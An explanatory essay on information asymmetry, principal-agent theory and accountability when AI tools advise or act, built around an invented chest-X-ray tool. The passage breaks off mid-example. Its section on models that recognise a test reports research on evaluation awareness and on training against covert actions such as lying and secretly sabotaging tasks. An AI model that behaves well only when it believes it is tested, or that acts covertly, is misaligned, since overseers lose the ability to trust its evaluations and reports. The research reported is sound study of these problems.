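# Asymmetric information in human and machine decision-making: who decides and who is held accountable

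## Who knows what when an AI system advises or acts

Information is asymmetric when one party to a decision knows something relevant that another does not. For example, the seller of a used car knows about faults that the buyer does not, and an employee knows how hard she worked last week while her manager can only guess. Economists began to study these gaps closely in the 1960s and 1970s. They found that a gap can do harm even when nobody lies, because it affects which deals people make, how much care they take afterwards and who in an organisation really controls a decision.

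AI systems bring more parties into a decision. When software recommends a diagnosis or rejects a loan application, one firm has built it, another organisation uses it, an employee is supposed to monitor it, and a person who may never have heard of it is affected by the result. Each of these parties has only part of the relevant knowledge.

### The parties to one X-ray

Suppose a company, the developer, builds a tool that reads chest X-rays. For each image, the tool drafts a report, draws a box around any suspicious shadow and scores how likely the shadow is to be cancer. A hospital, the deployer, buys the tool and puts it to use. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, looks at the draft, changes it if she sees fit and signs it. She is the overseer, the person whose job is to check, approve or stop what an AI system proposes. The patient is the affected person because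 his treatment depends on the report. A regulator decides whether the developer may sell the tool and monitors it for problems afterwards.

The case is invented, and real ones have more people in them. The knowledge might lie roughly like this:

| Party | What it knows | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which images went into training; the results of every internal test, including unpublished ones | How staff use the tool on a busy ward; what became of the patients |
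| Hospital (deployer) | Its own scanners, patients, staffing and workload | Tests the developer kept to itself; how closely a radiologist looked at a given image |
| Radiologist (overseer) | The patient's history, the referring doctor's worry, her own care in reading the image | Why the tool marked one patch of lung and not another; its record on patients like this one |
| Patient (affected person) | His symptoms and habits, including those he never mentioned; how he felt six months later | How good the tool is; how carefully anyone checked it; often, that there was a tool |
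| Regulator | What the developer filed for approval; incident reports from many hospitals | Failures that nobody reports; daily practice in this hospital |
| The tool | The image, any data the hospital feeds in with it, and patterns from a very large number of earlier images | Everything outside that input, such as a remark the patient made in the corridor |

In the last row, "knows" means only that the information enters the tool's computation and can affect the output. The corridor remark is an example of contextual information, which is what the human knows about a case and the AI system does not.

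Parties higher up the chain know more about some things and less about others. The developer, for example, knows the most about the tool and the least about the patient. Some questions require knowledge from two parties. Whether the tool is safe in this hospital depends on how it performs on each type of scanner, which the developer has measured, and on which scanners the hospital owns. Even if both are honest, neither can answer the question until they share what they know.

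### Principals, agents and the two things an agent can hide

When a hospital has a radiologist read X-rays, economists call the hospital the principal, the party that delegates a task, and the radiologist the agent, the party that carries it out. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, gave an early general definition, under which an agency relationship arises whenever one party acts for another in some domain of decisions. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, tied the idea to a contract under which the principal gives the agent some authority to decide. The same party can hold both roles, as the hospital does when it delegates to the radiologist while acting as the patient's agent.

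Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, applied the terms "principal" and "agent" to people who have no contract with each other. He treated a careless driver as the agent and the person the driver hits as the principal, because the driver's care affects the victim, who cannot observe it. Arrow conceded that this use of language may seem odd, but it fits the patient, who never dealt with the developer and may not know the developer's name, yet depends on how thoroughly the developer tested the tool. Arrow also treated society as the principal of a polluter it cannot fully monitor, and a regulator is in much the same position towards the developer.

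The tool also carries out a delegated task, and people commonly call such systems agents, though they may not be agents in the economist's sense. It is also unclear whose agent the tool would be. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, point out that the user gives the instructions, but model providers, platforms or advertisers, which they call "shadow principals", may have shaped the goals the system pursues. If the firm behind the X-ray tool also sold CT scanners, it would profit from a tool that recommended follow-up scans slightly too often, and a radiologist would find it hard to tell that bias from genuine caution.

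Principals often delegate because the agent knows more than they do. Ross remarked that for some questions this is the whole reason for having an agent. This is awkward, because the principal would need the same knowledge to check the agent's work.

Arrow divided the resulting problems into two types. In a case of **hidden information**, the agent has observed something that the principal has not. The principal may see what the agent does and still be unable to tell whether it was the right thing to do. Suppose the developer's internal tests show that the tool misses more tumours on images from portable bedside machines, but the developer recommends the tool for every ward. The hospital sees the recommendation but not the tests, so it does not know that a better-informed buyer would not use the tool on some of those wards.

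In a case of **hidden action**, the principal cannot observe the agent's conduct. Arrow added a second condition, that the result must depend only partly on the conduct. Otherwise the principal could infer the conduct from the result. The radiologist's review of the draft meets both conditions. Her signature looks the same after three minutes of study as after a glance. Later events do not reveal which it was, because many images show nothing wrong, so a glance often does no harm, and even a careful reader will sometimes miss a tumour.

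The literature often calls hidden information and hidden action "adverse selection" and "moral hazard", insurance terms that, in Arrow's view, fit only special cases. Hidden information and hidden action describe who cannot see what, while adverse selection and moral hazard are harms that can result. Adverse selection occurs when one side cannot judge quality before the parties deal, so poor options crowd out good ones. Moral hazard occurs when nobody can observe an agent's conduct or care after delegation and others bear some of the consequences of carelessness. Hidden information can also arise long after the contract, as when a radiologist in her tenth year at a hospital notices a faint shadow and has not yet told anyone.

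The distinction between moral hazard and adverse selection took about twenty years to settle. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, observed that an insurer who looks only at results cannot tell avoidable losses from unavoidable ones, which weakens the insured person's incentive to prevent the avoidable ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that hidden quality can shrink or destroy a market, and noted that Arrow had stressed moral hazard without explicitly making the point about adverse selection. Ross then stated the general problem of choosing a fee that gets an agent to act as the principal wishes.

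Jensen and Meckling added a way to count agency costs, which they defined as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour (bonding), and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. For the hospital, monitoring might mean spot checks on signed reports, and bonding might mean a warranty from the developer. The remaining loss is whatever harm these measures fail to prevent, and Jensen and Meckling thought it would not be zero in most agency relationships.

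### Ignorance that everyone shares, and facts that only experts can read

In his discussion of medical care, Arrow distinguished shared uncertainty from asymmetric information. Neither the doctor nor the patient can predict recovery with certainty. But their information is asymmetric because the doctor knows far more than the patient about what a treatment may do, and both are aware of this.

An information gap can also develop where none existed. In Akerlof's model, buyers of new cars know only the odds of getting a bad one. An owner learns how good the car is by driving it for a while, so when he wants to sell it, he knows more about it than the buyer does. This difference causes the market to collapse in the model. Trade continues when both sides have the same estimates of quality, however rough.

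Sometimes even the developer cannot explain why an AI system produced a particular output. An X-ray tool might mark a patch of lung where the radiologist sees nothing, and the developer's engineers may be able to print out every number inside the model without finding a reason that a doctor could use. Stocker and Lehr suggest that the technology behind generative AI's abilities may also make it hard to steer, and they give black-box behaviour and unpredictable outcomes as examples. When nobody has an explanation, a duty to disclose will produce only documents. Further testing might help, as might a rule that staff should not act on such outputs alone.

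Not knowing why a tool errs should not excuse its developer, for two reasons. First, an engineer who cannot explain the errors may still know how often they occur and on which kinds of image. This is ordinary hidden information, which disclosure can remedy. Second, some shared ignorance is a choice. A developer that never tested its tool on portable machines can truthfully say that it does not know how the tool performs on them, but it could have found out with a modest study. It also knows that it never ran the test, while a hospital may well assume that somebody did.

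People can also have the same information but differ in the expertise needed to interpret it. Suppose a patient gets a copy of his X-ray. He now has the same image as the radiologist, and no one has hidden anything from him, but he lacks the training to read it. He needs a second doctor rather than more documents. A small hospital has the same problem when the developer publishes a long technical file and nobody on the staff can judge the statistics. Its remedy is to hire someone who can, or to share such a person with other hospitals.

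In practice, expertise and information asymmetry overlap. Arrow attributed the doctor's advantage to the complexity of medical knowledge and treated it as an inequality of information, even though anyone can look up much of that knowledge. Once a radiologist has read the film, she also knows whether there is a nodule. Until she reports it, the asymmetry exists in the strict sense, because she knows a particular fact that the patient does not.

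Arrow also wrote that buyers nearly always lack knowledge of how a product is made, but that this seldom matters because they understand well enough what it will do for them. Medical care is different because patients lack knowledge of the consequences of what they buy. By that standard, a hospital does not need to understand how a neural network turns an image into a score, but it does need to know how often the score will be wrong for its own patients.

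### Who may decide, who does decide, and who must answer for it

Information also affects control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They drew on the sociologist Max Weber, who observed that the staff of a bureaucracy can have substantial control over it without owning any of its resources.

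A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, she risks choosing something worse. So she approves what he proposes, and he in effect makes the decision even though she holds the formal authority. Aghion and Tirole argue that this is sensible given how little she knows, and that overload makes it more common because a superior with too many decisions has little time to learn about any of them. They develop the argument in a formal model of authority, but the idea does not depend on the algebra.

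Under the hospital's rules, the radiologist has formal authority over every report she signs. When she has time to read the image before opening the draft, she also has real authority. When the queue is long and she has an hour left, she signs most reports without forming her own view of the image. The content of those reports then depends on the tool, and for borderline shadows it depends on whoever chose the score at which the tool draws a box. That may have been an engineer at the developer who has no medical licence and has never been inside the hospital.

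The hospital might go further and let the tool file its "nothing abnormal" reports without a doctor's signature. The system would then be acting rather than advising. This is more open in one respect, because everyone can see that no doctor reviewed the image. When a signature is required, a doctor can sign without reviewing the image, and this can go unnoticed for years.

Accountability means having to answer for the decision. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify what he did, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a medical board or the hospital's own inquiry. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, is one form of accountability.

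Under this definition, accountability requires both the actor and the forum to have information. The actor must have reasons to give, and a radiologist who signed off after a glance can say little more than that the tool found nothing. The forum must know whom to ask and be able to judge the answers. If nobody outside the developer has heard of the tests on portable machines, an inquiry is unlikely to ask to see them.

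A doctor who reads a scan alone and is accountable to the patient for her report has the right to decide and most of the relevant knowledge, and she stands to suffer if she was careless. An AI tool can divide these among different people. For example, if the tool misses a tumour on a bedside image, the radiologist had the right to decide, the developer had the knowledge that would have changed her decision, and the patient is harmed by the missed cancer.

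Fama and Jensen (1983) studied organisations, including nonprofits, in which the people who decide are not the people who bear the risk. They proposed that such organisations survive partly because their contracts have some people start and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. A tool that drafts a report and a radiologist who approves it seem to divide the work in the same way. But if Aghion and Tirole are right, a poorly informed superior approves nearly everything, so the radiologist's review protects the patient only to the extent that the radiologist can find out enough to refuse.

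One could bring the knowledge to the person who decides, or give the decision to whoever has the knowledge. Both options have drawbacks, and *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) centres its account of how markets and firms assign the right to decide on the cost of transferring information. Neither option determines who bears the consequences of a bad decision. The question linking authority to accountability is therefore what happens to the quality of decisions, and to the care people take over them, when one party has the right to decide, another has the relevant knowledge and a third bears the consequences.

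## Choosing an AI system whose quality is hidden

The hospital first had to choose an X-ray tool. Every vendor claimed high accuracy, and each had seen far more of its own test results than it showed. A hospital in this position may make a bad purchase, but Akerlof argued that the harm can spread further, because what buyers are willing to pay affects which products stay on sale.

### From used cars to software

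In one version of Akerlof's used-car model, cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car could therefore be sold at a price that benefits both sides, but buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. At a price of $1,000, owners who value their cars above $1,000 keep them. The cars left on offer are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, more owners withdraw, the average car on offer is worth about $560 to a buyer, and again nobody will pay the price. The same happens at every lower price, so the market disappears.

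The owner of a good car withdraws because she would rather keep it than sell it at a low price. A software vendor gives up nothing by selling one more copy, but a good vendor may still leave the market if a low price does not cover the cost of maintaining quality. A careful vendor tests its tool on many makes of scanner, tests it again after each update and employs people to answer when a ward reports a problem.

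Suppose a reliable X-ray tool is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its vendor $60,000 a year to test and support for that hospital. An unreliable tool is worth $30,000 and costs $20,000. Hospitals cannot tell the two apart, but they know how common each kind is, and they compete for tools until the price equals the average value. If half the tools are reliable, the price is $65,000 and both kinds sell. If only 40% are reliable, the price is $58,000, and reliable vendors leave because they would lose $2,000 a year on every contract. Hospitals then realise that only unreliable tools remain, and the price falls to $30,000, at which unreliable vendors still earn $10,000 a year per contract.

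The tipping point comes when three in seven tools, or about 43%, are reliable, which makes the average value 60. A small change in the mix near that point has a large effect. If ten vendors sell one contract each and four of them are reliable, trade in all ten tools would create a total gain of 220 (40 from each reliable tool and 10 from each unreliable one). Once the reliable vendors leave, the gain falls to 60.

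Real vendors might take longer to leave the market. A vendor that has already paid for its tests will accept 58 for the current version and leave when the next version needs testing. The example also assumes that each vendor's quality is fixed. A vendor that can choose its quality has a reason to cut it even when the price is 65, because it earns only 5 from the reliable tool but would earn 45 if it dropped the tests and no hospital noticed. The reliable tool can therefore disappear even if its vendor stays in business.

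### Certificates, refunds and pilots

A reliable vendor would like to prove that it is reliable, and *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when this is possible. In Spence's model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people find education less costly. They may therefore get a degree that others would not find worthwhile, and employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. Such a signal must be costly, and more so for those who lack the quality.

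Suppose vendors can obtain a test certificate. The reliable vendor spends 10 on it, mostly on fees. The unreliable vendor would have to spend 80 to get its tool through the test. Hospitals pay 100 for a certified tool and 30 for any other.

| Vendor's choice | Reliable vendor earns | Unreliable vendor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Sell without a certificate at 30 | −30 (so it leaves) | 10 |
| Sell with a certificate at 100 | 30 | 0 |
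| Sell with a certificate at 100, after training on the test has become possible | 30 | 40 |

In the second row, only the reliable vendor wants the certificate, so hospitals are right to trust the certificate. It distinguishes reliable vendors from unreliable ones as long as it costs an unreliable vendor more than 70, the difference between the two prices.

If the test questions become public, the unreliable vendor can train its tool on them and pass for 40 instead of 80, though the tool gets no better with patients. The vendor then earns 40 with the certificate and 10 without, so it buys one too. As hospitals find that some certified tools disappoint them, they pay less for certified tools. With four reliable vendors and six unreliable ones, three of the unreliable vendors buy the certificate. A certified tool is then worth 70 on average, and a fourth unreliable vendor would gain nothing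 by joining. At 70, the reliable vendor only just covers its costs of 60 for quality and 10 for fees, so it leaves the market if training on the test becomes any cheaper.

The buyer can also take the first step, through what economists call screening. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers who cannot see which customers are high risks. An insurer can offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low one. Customers who know they are low risks accept the partial cover and high-risk customers pay for full cover, so each customer's choice reveals their risk to the insurer.

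A hospital could screen vendors by offering 100 for a tool, to be refunded in full if the tool misses an agreed target in its first year. Suppose a reliable tool would miss the target one time in ten and an unreliable one eight times in ten. The expected refunds are 10 and 80, the same as the original costs of the certificate, so only the reliable vendor accepts. Training on a public test does not help the unreliable vendor, because the tool is judged on the hospital's own patients. But the vendor must still be solvent when the refund is due, and both sides need a measure of failure that a court could check. A missed tumour may not be discovered within the year, and the vendor may blame the hospital's scanners or staff.

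Payment by result works in much the same way, since a vendor that expects good results will let more of its fee depend on them. A pilot lets the hospital learn about the tool's quality directly before committing to it.

### Benchmark scores as certificates

Buyers of general-purpose AI models rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A high score is good evidence that a model has the ability a buyer wants only if the score is much harder to get without that ability. The best-documented evidence on this comes from programming benchmarks.

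SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model reads a description of a fault and writes a repair, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI introduced this version in 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems and removed unsuitable ones. Developers across the industry then quoted scores on it when they released new models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped quoting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each. They found serious defects in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working repairs. Others checked for features that the description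 did not require. The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected, but that is still about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could solve those 82 from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%.

OpenAI also looked for signs that models had seen the problems during training. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem for some tasks. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because developers commonly train models on public code, which is where the problems come from. The effect on the certificate is the same as in the example, because exposure makes a high score easier to achieve without a matching gain in ability.

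The two faults also compound each other. Solutions to one problem had to use a parameter called `edit_only` to pass, though the description did not clearly require it. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes and passed. An equally capable programmer who had never seen the notes would probably have failed, so scores on such problems depend on prior exposure.

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks. It later audited that test too, and withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, an AI-assisted review found 27.4%, and OpenAI estimated roughly 30%. If that estimate is right, a model that passed every sound task would still have needed to pass about a third of the broken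 ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests accept incomplete repairs, so broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them.

OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, so it has an interest in which tests people trust. But it published examples that others can check, and the second audit overturned OpenAI's own recommendation. OpenAI also reported that exposure was rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro than on the older test. The rise to 80.3% therefore probably reflects some real progress, but a buyer cannot tell how much from the score.

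Keeping test tasks private makes it less likely that a model has seen them before, but a score can still mislead in other ways. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, keeps some of the games private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on these games, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the day OpenAI released it in September 2026.

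The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to its task and manages its memory. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

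OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness understates its models' performance. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) described a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol model solved all six levels with the two settings switched on. Any paying developer can use the same settings. The higher score may be the better guide for a buyer who will use them, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different companies.

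The score became misleading when people quoted it without the method. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was measured with the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score on its general index as the model it replaced. A vendor with several true scores can be expected to lead with the best one.

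The vendor of the X-ray tool may have measured its accuracy only on sharp images that came with a full patient history. If the hospital's system gives the tool a compressed image and no history, the hospital is buying a tool that the vendor never tested under those conditions.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models are harder still to assess because they may behave differently when their input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition of tests "evaluation awareness." It matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether a model hides a mistake or breaks a rule.

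*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI. The researchers trained two models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task. They then tested the models in 26 settings, many unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

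Over the same training, the models' written reasoning more often included the possibility that they were being tested. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The researchers altered o3's reasoning about being tested and found that such reasoning reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test, but Apollo Research could not say how much.

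In a separate OpenAI training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, the rate rose from 2.0% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one, though nobody had set out to teach the model to spot tests. These rates include only recognition that the model wrote down, so they may understate how often it recognized a test. However, the models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly, and sometimes they misbehaved even when they guessed correctly.

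*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise when they are being tested, and offers a way to measure how recognisable a given benchmark is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one model's alignment because the model referred to being tested so often. But models that recognise a test may not change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier research in which only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than one percentage point in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether they believed they were being observed. It also cites a finding that models' openly stated awareness had little effect on their behaviour. The size of the problem therefore has to be measured separately for each model.

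In the lemons case, the used-car seller knows about the fault. A developer whose model behaves well only in tests may know no more than the buyer, because the developer learns about the model's conduct largely through tests. Even an honest developer can therefore issue a worthless certificate. A language model that drafts reports and orders follow-up scans might be able to reason about whether it is in a trial, which a simple program that scores X-rays for shadows cannot do.

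### What cheap writing did to job applications

AI can also destroy a signal that people send to each other. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take some effort. If tailoring was easier for more able workers, as in Spence's model, employers could learn something about a worker's ability from a well-tailored proposal.

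The study covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task. They gave extra weight to tailoring but did not count it in text that a worker had copied from an earlier proposal. They estimated a worker's effort from the time between first clicking on the job and submitting the application.

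Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote better-tailored ones, and those who put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. In the later sample, from March 2024 onwards, the figure was $14.85. By then, Freelancer.com had added a tool that wrote proposals for workers. Proposals from that tool scored more than twice the earlier average for tailoring, but those that workers had spent longest on tended to score lower, and a good proposal no longer predicted a successful job.

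To estimate the effect on who gets work, Galdin and Silbert modelled the earlier market and then removed all written signals from the model. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The mechanism resembles that of the X-ray tools. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so less able workers undercut them once employers could no longer tell the two apart. Employers lost almost nothing, because lower wages made up for weaker workers.

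Those hiring shifts come from a simulated market with no written signal, whereas in the real data the value of a good proposal fell by about 42%. The changes over time may also have had other causes, since AI altered the work as well as the applications. But two other studies support the same conclusion. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which used data from the same platform, found that access to the writing tool brought applicants more replies from employers and improved weaker writers' letters most. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise found that language models helped weaker applicants most and made cover letters less informative, though the improved letters did not win more interviews.

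The economist Bo Cowgill argues in empiricrafting's podcast interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can make differences in skill harder to see under some conditions and easier to see under others. If the most skilled applicants also benefit most from AI, their applications may stand out more than before.

### Reputation, repeat purchase and the buyer's own trial

The lemons model describes a single sale to a buyer who learns nothing about the product's quality in time to act on it. Economists have long disagreed about how well the model fits even the used-car market. Hospitals differ from the model's buyer because they renew contracts, talk to other hospitals and can try an AI tool before they buy it.

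When hospitals buy repeatedly, a vendor that expects to stay in the market has a reason to keep testing its tool. Suppose hospitals pay 100 for the first year and then discover the tool's true quality. A vendor that keeps up its quality earns 40 every year. One that drops its tests earns 80 in the first year and 10 a year after that, because hospitals then pay only 30. The careless vendor is still ahead after two years, by 90 to 80, but after three the careful one leads by 120 to 100.

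The result depends on how soon the hospital discovers how good the tool is. If missed tumours take three years to come to light, the careless vendor keeps its advantage for much longer. The hospital must also be able to stop using the tool, which is harder once staff and records depend on it. A vendor's reputation is also based on past versions of its tool. If the vendor replaces the underlying model every few months, last year's good record may be evidence of the vendor's habits but not of the current tool's quality.

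Evidence from Freelancer.com suggests that reputation can only partly replace a lost signal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation one standard deviation better helped a worker as much as cutting their price by $27.96 before ChatGPT, and by $46.24 in the later sample. Employers were evidently giving more weight to workers' records. But in the model of the earlier market, reputation and the other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Reputation also doesn't help newcomers. More than 70% of the workers in the earlier sample had never been hired on the platform, and a young company with an excellent X-ray tool has the same problem.

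A trial helps newcomers because it does not depend on a track record. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests live tests for some jobs, or hiring someone to do the first tenth of the work before offering the rest. The hospital can similarly run the tool on old X-rays whose outcomes it already knows. The vendor cannot have trained the tool on these X-rays if they never left the hospital, and the test reflects the hospital's own scanners and settings.

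AI may make such checks cheaper. OpenAI used AI systems to find many of the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. *Generative AI and Information Asymmetry* (Zhang, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which more precise AI-generated signals let buyers distinguish good sellers from bad. The basic model assumes that sellers cannot manipulate those signals. In an extension that allows manipulation, a high enough cost or penalty deters it, the same condition that made the test certificate work at 80 and fail at 40.

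A trial also needs enough cases. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 old images, 20 of which show cancer. A good tool misses 10% of cancers and a bad one 30%, so on average the good tool would miss two and the bad one six, but the results will vary by chance. If the hospital rejects any tool that misses four or more, it will reject a good tool about 13% of the time and accept a bad one about 11% of the time. Five such hospitals that pooled their images would have 100 cancers, and if they accepted only tools that missed 19 or fewer, both error rates would fall below 1%. Pooling works less well if the hospitals use different scanners, since a tool can do well on the combined images and badly at one of the hospitals. Small buyers may therefore still need independent audits, mandatory disclosure or an insurer's judgement.

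## Who should decide: authority and the effort to find out

Suppose the hospital now wants its X-ray tool to recommend what to do about a doubtful shadow: a CT scan, a biopsy or another X-ray in a few weeks. The radiologist can recommend one of these too, so the hospital must decide whose choice prevails when they disagree. How often the radiologist is right depends on how hard she studies each case, and she has less reason to study a case if her conclusion is unlikely to count. This complicates the obvious rule, which is to let whichever of them is right more often decide.

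### Why overruling discourages effort

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an agent must choose one project from several that look alike until somebody investigates. Here the projects are the possible follow-ups, the agent is the radiologist and the principal is the head of her department. The radiologist chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which equals her probability of learning what every follow-up would achieve. The head learns this with probability E.

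The head and the radiologist may want different things. For example, the radiologist might favour scans because they protect her from complaints. The head's best option is worth B to the head, and the radiologist's favourite is worth αB to the head. The radiologist's favourite is worth b to her, and the head's best option is worth βb to her. Aghion and Tirole call α and β congruence parameters, which lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the interests of the head and the radiologist agree.

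A blind choice would be worse than doing nothing, so an uninformed head approves the radiologist's proposal, which is worth αB on average.

If the head keeps formal authority, the radiologist's findings matter only when the head has learned nothing, so learning is worth (1 − E)b to the radiologist. If the radiologist has authority, nobody can overrule her. She gains b by learning but gives up the Eβb she could expect from following the head's advice, so learning is worth (1 − Eβ)b. With E = 0.4 and β = 0.5, learning is worth 0.6b to her without authority and 0.8b with it, so she works harder when she has the right to decide.

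In Aghion and Tirole's model, a more active superior makes a subordinate's work less likely to affect the decision, which weakens the subordinate's incentive to do it. An overloaded superior loses control of some decisions but gets more effort from subordinates. In ordinary monitoring, by contrast, everyone knows in advance what misconduct looks like, and closer supervision improves behaviour.

Formal authority changes the decision itself only when both people are informed and disagree. If the head is very likely to be informed, the radiologist's effort adds little and the head should keep the decision. Aghion and Tirole show that this holds whenever E is at least α.

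Authority also affects what people tell each other. Suppose the radiologist knows something that would make the head's investigation easier. If the head then finds the answer, the radiologist gets βb but loses the chance e of getting her own favourite. When β is smaller than e, she does better to keep quiet. A radiologist who holds authority has no such reason to keep quiet, because the head's knowledge can only help her.

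### Delegating or asking for advice

Sometimes the agent already has the information, and the principal must choose between delegating the decision and asking for advice. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) summarises Dessein's 2002 result that delegation is better if both sides know the agent's bias and the conflict of interest is small compared with the principal's uncertainty.

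Suppose the best day for a follow-up scan could be any of the next 100, all equally likely. The radiologist knows the best day but prefers to scan five days earlier. If the hospital lets her decide, every scan is five days early. If it asks her and then decides, she has a reason to exaggerate how early the scan should be, so the hospital has a reason to discount her advice. At best, she can credibly indicate only which of three broad ranges contains the best day, and the typical error is about 13 days. If the harm grows with the square of the error, letting her decide is still better until her bias reaches about 29 days. Beyond that, the hospital does better by always choosing day 50.

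Dessein also found that a principal who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless the conflict is extreme. But his case for delegation can fail if the principal has private information too, if the agent is only partly informed, or if the size of the conflict depends on what the agent knows. The last problem arises when a hospital suspects that a developer favours CT scans but cannot tell in which cases.

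Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested such a case in the laboratory. A manager chose among three projects, and only a worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three situations both wanted the same project, and in the fourth their preferences were opposed. The manager could ask the worker for advice or let the worker choose, and could forbid some projects when letting the worker choose. In theory, a manager who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement exceeds 70%, two if it is between about 52% and 70%, and only one if it is lower.

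Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits when agreement was less likely. A hospital could restrict an AI tool in the same way, by letting it book repeat X-rays and CT scans but never a biopsy. However, the choice between delegating and asking showed no significant steady relationship with the chance of agreement, and many managers kept authority. Keeping it hurt them less than theory predicted, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted.

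### An AI in place of the informed superior

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the principal an AI system that investigates on the principal's behalf. With probability E, and at no extra cost, the AI learns what every option is worth and identifies the best one for the principal. Otherwise, it makes no recommendation.

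The hospital first gives formal authority to the AI or to the radiologist. The radiologist then chooses her effort e, knowing E, which lowers her own payoff by g(e). The one without authority reports what it has learned, and the one with authority picks an option. If neither has learned anything, the patient gets routine follow-up, which has a payoff of zero.

| | Radiologist decides | AI decides |
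|---|---|---|
| Hospital's payoff | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
| Radiologist's payoff | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| Her best effort satisfies | g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b | g′(e) = (1 − E)b |

The bottom row gives the two first-order conditions, which set the cost of a little more effort equal to its benefit to her. The benefits are the same as in the original model. Since β is at most 1, she puts in at least as much effort when she decides as when the AI does. In both cases, a more capable AI reduces her effort.

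For example, suppose her disutility from effort is g(e) = e²/2, so that g′(e) = e. Let b = 1, B = 100, α = 0.9 and β = 0.5. With no AI, her effort is 1, so she always learns the answer and the hospital gets 90.

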